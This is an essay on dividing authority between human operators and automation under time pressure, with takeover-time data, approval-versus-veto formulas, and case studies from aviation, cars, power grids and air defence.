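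Experiments most often give drivers seven seconds of warning, which some experimenters consider too short. In a separate experiment on takeover times that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, about one driver in twelve would not have begun to steer or brake after seven seconds. The takeovers in that experiment were not urgent, so the drivers might be quicker in an emergency, but a car maker could hardly accept one late response in twelve.

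### What regulators count on

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the UN treaty record, it has been in force since January 2021.

When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver has not taken over, the car may begin slowing to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. From 130 kilometres an hour, stopping at the normal maximum braking rate of 4 metres per second squared would take about nine more seconds.

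Ten seconds is nearly four times the average in Zhang and colleagues' data and slightly more than Liang and colleagues' takeover time and buffer combined. But the length of the margin matters less than the car's ability to stop safely on its own, because a sleeping driver will miss any deadline. For a foreseeable event, such as the motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

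The regulation leaves the fastest events to the machine, as Bainbridge recommended. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or steer clear. After a severe failure, it may begin its stop without waiting ten seconds, although it may no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements.

Some of the rules also shorten the time the driver needs. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or head movements, and must turn off any entertainment on its built-in screens when it asks the driver to take over. Turning off the screens doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. This is a serious gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover.

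UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) then sent governments a draft regulation, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

Nuclear designers allow far more time. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 helps them decide how soon after an accident begins they may count on an operator to take a safety-related action. It allows time to diagnose the problem as well as to act. If the plant needs the action sooner, equipment has to perform it automatically. Designers in several countries, including Germany and Britain, use a simpler convention and generally don't count on any operator action for the first thirty minutes.

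A trained crew will often act in much less than thirty minutes, but the margin allows for cases in which they misread the alarms or disagree about the cause. It also makes designers build a plant that can stay safe for half an hour without operator action, which gives operators more time instead of hurrying them. Car makers are less able to do this, because a car can rarely stay safe for that long without a driver or a working automated system, but a safe automatic stop serves much the same purpose.

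The convention does not remove the danger of handing over control during normal operation. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, treat a bad handover between machine and operator as a separate major hazard. They cite a 2010 incident at an American plant, when an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the reactor's power rise too far within about forty seconds. They say a handover can also go wrong if, for example, the machine signals for help too late or a person takes over without knowing the state of the plant. They argue that designers should not adopt high levels of automation until they can show that the risk of bad handovers is acceptable.

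### Watching lengthens the time required

All these times depend on what the person was doing beforehand. Under the leftover principle, the person has often just been watching, so they have to regain an understanding of the situation before choosing what to do.

A person also takes longer to notice a problem if they have stopped looking. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare ordinary driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road at all times. Drivers looked away from the road more under partial automation, a medium-sized difference (0.51 standard deviations). They did not find the work significantly easier overall.

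The result for looking away is fairly solid, because Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. They did find such signs for side tasks, such as using a phone, which drivers did more under partial automation in simulators but not significantly more on real roads. The studies compared where drivers looked, not how fast they took over, so the delay is an inference. American guidelines begin to treat a single glance as distracting at two seconds, which is almost as long as an average takeover.

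In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) found that drivers of highly automated cars, who no longer have to watch the road, completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on a screen as people driving by hand. Their situation awareness got worse if they did something unrelated to driving, but it could be better than in manual driving if they had a reason to look for hazards or an experimenter told them to.

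Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough estimate of the delay in an urgent situation, predicting 1.62 seconds for drivers who were supposed to be watching the road and 2.15 seconds for those who were not. The half-second difference is small, but it covers only the time to the first response. In a process plant, where operators used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, regaining that feel could take far longer.

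Suppose the grid company automates the routine adjustments its operator used to make all afternoon, and the operator then needs 100 seconds instead of 40 to understand an overload. With a two-minute deadline and the same relative spread as before, the share of responses made in time falls from about 75 per cent to 38 per cent, although the operator has the same skill and switches.

Automation can also shorten the time available. Bainbridge warned that automatic corrections can hide a fault from the operator until very late, as they did on the Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The automatic controller should therefore detect unusual corrections and report them. For example, if grid software had to adjust the voltage ten times in an hour instead of twice, it could alert the operator before anything overloaded.

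An engineer who times operators after automating their routine work may conclude that people are too slow to choose remedies, when the automation caused the delays. If the engineer then automates that choice too, operators will have even less to do and will probably be slower at whatever remains. To find out whether people are too slow, the company should time its operators under each division of work it is considering, using failures they do not expect, and count how many responses come too late.

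## Who should hold authority when time runs short?

Suppose the grid company has timed its operators and knows how often they choose a remedy too late. It must now decide whether the software may act without them in those cases. In this debate, authority is the right to decide what happens when the person and the machine disagree or the person has not answered.

Some researchers want the person to keep authority at all times. Others would let the machine take authority when the person cannot act in time, or have the person set limits beforehand within which the machine may act alone. Such limits are usually best when time is short, but designers still need a rough idea of how often the machine chooses wrongly and how often a person would catch the mistake.

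### The person keeps the last word

The NASA scientist Charles Billings is the best-known advocate of human-centred automation. Inagaki describes its principle this way: a person must keep final authority over the automation, and only that person may decide when a task passes between them. Requiring the person's approval satisfies this principle, but giving them only a veto breaks it, in Inagaki's view, presumably because the machine goes ahead if the person does nothing.

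The best argument for giving people final authority is that designers cannot foresee every situation, so a machine that can overrule people will sometimes take an action its designers would have rejected. In 1994 an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the pilot accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing. The pilot decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down, but did not cancel the command correctly. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and corrected for it more and more strongly, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot had the authority to cancel the command, so formal authority is not enough if the person can't exercise it.

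Computers also fail, through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. Inagaki points out that if a computer can take control by itself, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. Hancock's pilots kept watching a computer that fired without them, which is some evidence for this.

A US National Research Council committee took a similar position on air traffic control. After much debate, it recommended automating the gathering and analysis of information but leaving most decisions to human controllers. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett objects to autonomy that "grabs the controls" and leaves people as passive overseers. She wants people and machines to work as teams that share responsibility. Such a team still needs a rule for what happens if one member has not answered by the deadline.

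### The machine takes over when the person cannot

The main difficulty with human authority, as William Rouse described it in 1988, is that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it, and someone with time to instruct and check an aid could probably do the task without one.

Some experiments support this. Harris and colleagues found that when workload rose suddenly, people might benefit less from automation they had to switch on themselves. Tired people were also less likely to switch it on. But in an experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, people did better when they chose the moment to hand over a task. People may judge that moment well when demands rise slowly, but this is little help in an emergency that lasts seconds.

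Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued for machine authority since the 1990s. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), Inagaki used probabilities to show that insisting on human control in every case is unwise, partly because people may ignore a warning they distrust.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied the same approach to cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer has to detect the danger (with probability *d*) and notice that the driver is not braking (*n*). If it only gives a warning, the driver must also respond in time (*h*):

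accidents prevented by a warning = *d* × *n* × *h*

accidents prevented by automatic braking = *d* × *n*

Since *h* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. With invented figures of .95 for *d*, .99 for *n* and .8 for *h*, a warning prevents about 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking about 94 per cent.

This comparison leaves out false alarms. If the computer detects a danger that isn't there, a warning is annoying, but hard braking may cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this risk but do not weigh it against the accidents that braking would prevent, so their formulas alone do not show that the car should brake.

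Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. With "hard protection", the computer briefly ignores the driver's steering. With "soft protection", it stiffens the wheel, but the driver can overpower it. In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, although the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. If so, a grid operator would probably accept software that acts when nobody responds, and resent software that locks a switch the operator is trying to open.

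Acceptance also depends on trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, thought it was not obvious that people would accept a machine with authority in time-critical situations. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied trust and self-confidence in people managing time-critical faults with automation. Trust alone is a poor guide to who should have authority, because a computer that is right 85 per cent of the time may still do better than an operator who misses half the deadlines.

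### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine that fails as an aircraft accelerates along the runway. If the aircraft is below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Once it reaches V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the length of the runway.

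Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false. The pilot may also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is right. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer does.

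In a simplified comparison with invented figures, 5 per cent of alerts are false. A computer with authority stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. A pilot with authority recognises false alerts but hesitates 10 per cent of the time and then stops late.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a late stop | 1 | 100 |
| Loss from an unnecessary stop | 4 | 20 |
| Expected loss with the pilot in authority | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
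| Expected loss with the computer in authority | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 5% × 20 = 1 |

At low speed, a moment's hesitation does little harm because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot's ability to recognise a false alert matters more. Just below V1, a late stop may send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Letting the computer decide then gives the lower expected loss unless more than half the alerts are false.

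Inagaki proved a more general result of this kind. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, who should have it depends on the situation. Inagaki calls this situation-adaptive autonomy.

The proof is only as reliable as its estimates of how often pilots hesitate and how often alerts are false. Pilots can practise this decision in simulators, which should make them hesitate less. Even if a computer had authority over engine failures, the pilot would still have to judge a burst tyre.

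Inagaki also showed that the display has to change if the pilot is to keep authority throughout. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot must interpret the message. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* that displaying "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. In a related experiment, however, improving the display alone led to less accurate decisions than moving authority between pilot and computer. A pilot who obeys an "Abort" message also leaves most of the decision selection to the computer and keeps only the chance to refuse.

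### Limits set in advance

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) argues that automation may take a life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such actions beforehand. People can then use their judgement while they have time to think, and the machine can act when time runs short.

The Aegis air-defence system on warships has modes that give the operator different amounts of control. In one, the operator controls everything. In another, the computer prepares the weapon but the operator must press the fire button. In a third, the system defends the ship without human intervention, because some attacks leave too little time for the crew to respond.

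At the start of a shift, a power grid operator could allow the software to cut power to factories that have agreed to it whenever a line would otherwise disconnect within two minutes. The software could cut up to 50 megawatts for at most ten minutes, and any other remedy would still need approval. The operator could check with the factories and test the rule on a simulator beforehand.

Whoever sets the limits can't foresee everything either, so it is safer to limit what the machine may do than to list situations in which it may do anything. Such a limit restricts the damage even when the software misreads the situation. Permissions can also go out of date. A factory that agreed to interruptions in spring may be running a delicate process in autumn. Each permission should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and the operator should be able to withdraw it at any time.

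The machine has the same authority that Inagaki would give it near V1, but only within limits already set by the people who will bear the consequences.

### Changing the level during operation

Authority can pass to the machine near a deadline or under a permission given earlier. Both are forms of adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes while people are working. The trigger can be an event, such as an engine alert; a measurement of the person's workload or performance; or a prediction from a model of how people behave. Events suit short deadlines best because the machine does not have to estimate the person's mental state. A measurement of poor performance may come only after the person has needed help.

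In an experiment reported in 2004, Kaber and Endsley tested whether designers could combine a good level of automation with a good schedule for turning it on and off. The level had the most influence on performance and situation awareness. The share of time under automation had the most influence on workload, and longer periods of automation made the work feel easier. But the benefits did not simply add up, because combining the level and the schedule that were each best for performance did not produce the best performance. Designers therefore have to test levels and schedules together. The automation switched on and off on a timetable, so the experiment does not show how well people cope when an emergency triggers the switch.

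In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) compared switching automation on and off at each of the four stages. Forty students, eight in each of five groups, cleared aircraft on a simulated radar screen while watching a gauge. When a student missed too many changes in the gauge, automated help with the radar task came on without warning, and it went off when the student was doing well again. One group got help with finding aircraft, one with analysing their movements, one with deciding which to clear first, and one with clearing them. The fifth group always worked by hand.

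Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better when sensing and action are switched between person and computer than when analysis and decisions are. In the second of two trials, students who sometimes had help clearing aircraft did better while working by hand than students who always worked by hand. Students also watched the gauge better when the computer helped them find or clear aircraft than when it helped with analysis.

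The evidence about decisions is weaker. The advantage of automated clearing over the other kinds of help was only marginally significant while the automation was on. Students with help in finding or clearing aircraft also had five aircraft on the screen at a time, while the other two groups with help had six. In the group with help in deciding, the computer sorted the aircraft by priority and the students had to carry out its instructions. The result is a reason to be careful about switching decision selection between person and computer, but not strong evidence against it.

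### When does it pay to require approval?

These arguments leave a designer needing a way to compare the mistakes that approval prevents with the delays it causes. A simple rule uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the machine's choice is wrong;
- *q* is the chance that the person stops a wrong choice;
- *r* is the chance that the person blocks a right choice or delays it past the deadline;
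- *W* is the loss averted by stopping a wrong choice;
- *M* is the loss from missing a right one.

If the machine must wait for approval, the person stops a wrong choice with probability *p* × *q*, saving *W* each time. The person blocks or delays a right choice with probability (1 − *p*) × *r*, losing *M* each time. Approval therefore pays if

*p* · *q* · *W* > (1 − *p*) · *r* · *M*

Suppose the grid software is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the operator catches half its mistakes. Stopping a wrong choice prevents 100 units of loss, and blocking or delaying a right one causes 20. Requiring the operator's approval then prevents an average loss of .01 × .5 × 100 = 0.5 units per decision. If the operator blocks or delays 5 per cent of the right choices, approval also causes an average loss of .99 × .05 × 20 = 0.99 units, so it does more harm than good. At 1 per cent, that loss falls to about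 0.2 units and approval is worthwhile. The break-even point is about 2.5 per cent.

With these values of *p*, *W* and *M*, the operator must be about twenty times as likely to stop a wrong choice as to lose a right one. That is hard to achieve, because an operator who becomes more suspicious will probably stop more right choices as well as more wrong ones, and one who approves everything will stop none.

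The time budget gives a minimum for *r*. With a two-minute deadline, the operator in the earlier example was late about a quarter of the time. If approving a remedy takes as long as choosing one, *r* is at least .25, and approval is worthwhile only if the software is wrong more than about one time in eleven.

*W* is easy to overestimate. If the operator rejects a bad remedy but has no time left to find a good one, the line disconnects anyway, and the rejection saves only the difference between that outcome and what the bad remedy would have caused.

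### What a veto changes

Silence blocks the machine's choice under approval and allows it under a veto, so changing from approval to veto lowers both *q* and *r*.

Let *s* be the share of cases in which the person answers in time. Let *c* be the chance that a person who answers rejects a wrong choice, and *f* the chance that they reject a right one.

Under approval: *q* = *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*) and *r* = *s* · *f* + (1 − *s*)

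Under a veto: *q* = *s* · *c* and *r* = *s* · *f*

The table uses the earlier values of *p*, *W* and *M*, with *s* = .95, *c* = .5 and *f* = .01.

| | *q* | *r* | Loss prevented | Loss caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | .525 | .0595 | 0.53 | 1.18 | −0.65 |
| Veto | .475 | .0095 | 0.48 | 0.19 | +0.29 |

Letting the operator veto a remedy is worthwhile here, but requiring the operator's approval is not. The operator fails to respond in only one case in twenty, but when approval is required, that silence nearly always blocks a correct remedy.

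If people answer equally often and equally well under both arrangements, approval is better than a veto only when *p* · *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *M*, meaning that blocking every unexamined choice does less harm than allowing every one. With *W* at 100 and *M* at 20, the software must be wrong more than one time in six for approval to be better. With *p* at 1 per cent, a wrong action must do about a hundred times as much harm as a missed right one. Some actions are that dangerous, such as sending current into a line that a repair crew is working on, and the software should never take them just because nobody objected.

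In practice, people may not answer equally well under both arrangements, because someone with a veto has to keep watching the machine. The time allowed for the veto must also fit within the deadline. If that time is too short for anyone to use, *q* and *r* both fall to zero and the system is fully automatic.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used computer simulations of an emergency procedure for a nuclear plant to compare three options: requiring the operator's approval, allowing a veto, and acting automatically and then reporting. Inagaki reports that allowing a veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, but that automatic action put the least mental load on the operator. Even after deciding how serious each mistake would be, a designer may have to choose between speed and workload.

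### Surprises and misjudgements

A machine that changes its role can surprise the people working with it. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse, France, during a test of how the autopilot handled an engine failure. Just as the crew reduced power on one engine, the autopilot changed to a mode for levelling off, and nobody noticed. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain a rate of climb that it had calculated with both engines at full power. The captain disconnected it too late to recover.

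Inagaki and colleagues added a level between 6 and 7, called 6.5, to reduce such surprises. At this level, the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it without waiting for a veto. This helps if the operator has time to understand the message, but a spoken warning that takes three seconds is too slow when the machine must act within one.

Switching control too often also causes trouble. Scallen, Hancock and Duley alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Grid software that takes over at a certain current should therefore hand back control only when the current has fallen well below that level. Otherwise, small fluctuations could make control switch back and forth.

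A machine that takes over must also determine when it is competent to do so and whether the person is failing to act. A car can detect fairly reliably whether the driver is pressing the brake, but it may have to infer an intention to change lanes from glances at a mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could wait for better information before acting, but a warning would then leave the driver less time to respond.

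The formulas also assume that errors in judging the traffic and errors in judging the driver are independent. If a fault in the car's computer affected both judgements, the formulas would give the wrong probabilities.

The driver may also be wrong about what the automation has detected. Suppose a car's cruise control is following the vehicle ahead when another cuts in between them. A driver who wrongly believes the system has detected the new vehicle may wait for the system to brake. Inagaki therefore wants the display to show what the automation has recognised.

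### Estimating error rates for rare events

The approval rule depends on *p*, which designers know least about in rare emergencies. If software has made no mistakes in *n* independent and representative trials, its makers can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. In the power-line example with *r* at 5 per cent, approval is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 2 per cent, so the company would need about 150 trials without a mistake to justify removing approval. With *r* at 1 per cent, it would need about 750.

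A real grid may not have 150 similar emergencies in a decade. A simulator can supply them quickly, but only the kinds someone has thought of. An average from routine faults may be far too low for an unusual one. The operator's *q* is just as uncertain, because the operator has not seen the unusual fault before either.

The company can deal with some of this uncertainty by limiting the harm a wrong choice can do. Suppose the software may only cut power to the willing factories for ten minutes, so that *W* is 10 instead of 100. With *q* at .5 and *r* at .05, requiring approval would then do more harm than good even if the software were wrong one time in ten.

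## What has happened in aircraft, cars, weapons and power grids?

Designers who lack data on rare emergencies can study past ones. Investigators have reconstructed several to the second, including who chose the response, who carried it out and how long they had. People did well when they had minutes to respond or had information the machine lacked, but badly when designers relied on them to correct a machine within seconds. Automatic action usually worked better at that speed, except when one bad reading could trigger it.

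### Fighters that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, or concentrate so closely on a target that they lose track of the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which selects and flies the escape manoeuvre.

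The computer stores a digital map of the terrain and continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. As long as that path clears the ground by a small margin, the computer does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, the computer levels the wings, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

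A pilot who was diving on purpose would normally have pulled up before the system activated. It activates this late because Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units, requires it to intervene only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots would soon switch off a computer that kept interrupting them in combat, so the engineers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

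Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save in which Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied air force who lost consciousness in flight and survived because the system flew the recovery. By late 2024, the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

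These counts come from the manufacturer and the Air Force, but they are more believable than most claims about accidents prevented because the computer acts so late that almost every pilot it rescues would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but this is an estimate.

Requiring approval would make no sense here, because an unconscious pilot cannot give it. The late trigger also keeps the error rate low, because by then there is seldom a good reason to keep diving. A false activation could still be dangerous, for example if the aircraft pulled up into another one just above it. According to Defence Blog, pilots can override the system. Figures for false activations are much harder to find than figures for saves, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two.

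### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Inagaki described. Its computer selects a climb or a descent, and the pilots fly it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

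One controller in Zurich was working at two stations while a colleague rested. Technicians had shut down the main telephone system and part of the radar's warning function for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded a climb on the Tupolev and a descent on the 757. The 757 crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his order to descend. The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

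The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds to follow the TCAS instruction, which was ample. Their problem was that the controller had told them to do the opposite, and the BFU found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to the Tupolev's manual, the controller's orders were more important than TCAS.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source, either the controller or the collision-avoidance system. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed the system, and both aircraft descended. They collided about 1,100 feet below their original height, so the Tupolev would have passed well beneath a 757 that had stayed level. If the Tupolev crew had climbed, the 757 would have passed beneath them.

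International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller gives the opposite instruction. This is sensible because the computers on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions and have more recent data than a controller's radar. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its instructions when one crew does not comply. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself, so the crew cannot choose the wrong instruction unless they disconnect it.

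### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the aircraft's tail to push the nose down. The computer both selected this action and carried it out. The pilots had to notice and cancel any unwanted push, but they did not know about MCAS before the first crash.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that the pilots countered the software more than twenty times. Each time they stopped correcting, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. The crash killed 189 people.

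Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault in about four seconds, but Boeing had a warning that this assumption was unsafe. The US House transportation committee wrote in its 2020 final report that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

In 2019 America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that Boeing's tests of how pilots reacted to MCAS had simulated the tail's movement but not the sensor failure that would have caused it. On the real flights, that failure also produced conflicting speed and height readings and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single one in the tests.

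Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, even though Boeing had told airlines how to stop the MCAS software. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors show the nose too high, and it cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes, all of which Boeing could have made before the first flight, reduce both the chance of a wrong action and the harm it can do, so safety depends much less on how fast the crew responds.

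### Braking before the driver does

In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver decides what to do and does it until a crash is a second or two away. If the driver hasn't braked by then, or hasn't braked hard enough, the car brakes for them.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than similar cars with neither feature. The reduction was 50 per cent for cars that also braked automatically. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20 per cent with warning alone and 56 per cent with both features.

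These figures allow a rough check on Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas, in which a warning prevents fewer accidents than braking because the driver must also respond in time. The ratio of 27 to 50 suggests that drivers responded in time a little over half the time. For crashes that injured people, the ratio is closer to one-third. Both are well below the 80 per cent in the earlier invented example. The ratios are only approximate because the cars and their owners differed in other ways, but the extra benefit of automatic braking is large.

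In 2025 a partnership that pools data from carmakers and the US government estimated a reduction of 46 per cent for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. The equipment has been less effective at protecting pedestrians. Cicchino found in 2022 that it reduced crashes with them by 27 per cent overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

False activations happen in cars too. In 2024 the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), widened an investigation to about three million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars braked for no apparent reason. The crash statistics include only some of this harm, because if a car brakes without cause and is hit from behind, researchers may count the crash against the driver behind.

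NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians, and sets a higher standard for the equipment. The agency forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*.

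The rule has not yet taken effect for carmakers. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, and the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing changes (Nelson Mullins, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In late November 2026 the agency moved to postpone the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the delay sound final in its headline, but Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes it as a proposal.

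NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the delay. Perez reports that the group finds the delay especially odd because the same department is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

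Most buyers will get some form of automatic braking whatever the government decides. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The delay mainly affects how well the braking must work, including behind another vehicle at up to 90 miles an hour and in the dark, when it has helped pedestrians least.

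### Tempe: emergencies left to the operator

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the computer for ordinary driving and on the operator behind the wheel for emergencies, but the operator was looking down at a phone.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of how she had been moving. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting on such a prediction, because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard, so it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

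Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 28 metres, which the car covered in 1.4 seconds. When the software predicted a collision, it was slightly too late to stop. Immediate full braking would still have cut the impact speed from about 39 miles an hour to between 15 and 20, at which pedestrians usually survive.

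A driver who was watching the road might have had about four seconds to notice Herzberg and brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had dealt with the problem of false alarms by leaving emergencies to the operator. But it had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and it expected that person to watch an uneventful road for hours with almost nothing else to do. Bainbridge had described the limits of human vigilance 35 years earlier.

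### Waymo: nobody behind the wheel

Waymo's driverless taxis have no operator to take over in an emergency. The car selects and carries out its own actions, though remote staff can respond when it sends a query about an unclear situation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports company figures showing that Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

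The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is too large to explain away easily. The analysis provides less evidence about deaths. American drivers average roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so even at that rate we would expect only three or four deaths over this distance.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, it stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

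The suspension is consistent with the crash figures. Avoiding a collision takes fast, well-practised responses, and the cars are good at those. Understanding why police have parked across a freeway takes knowledge of an unusual situation, but there is usually time to stop and get help from a person at a distance, provided the car detects that it needs help. Entering a closed road without hitting anybody does not appear in injury statistics, so the company needs other measures to detect that kind of mistake.

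### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects. The crew must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

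A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. According to the British defence ministry's summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

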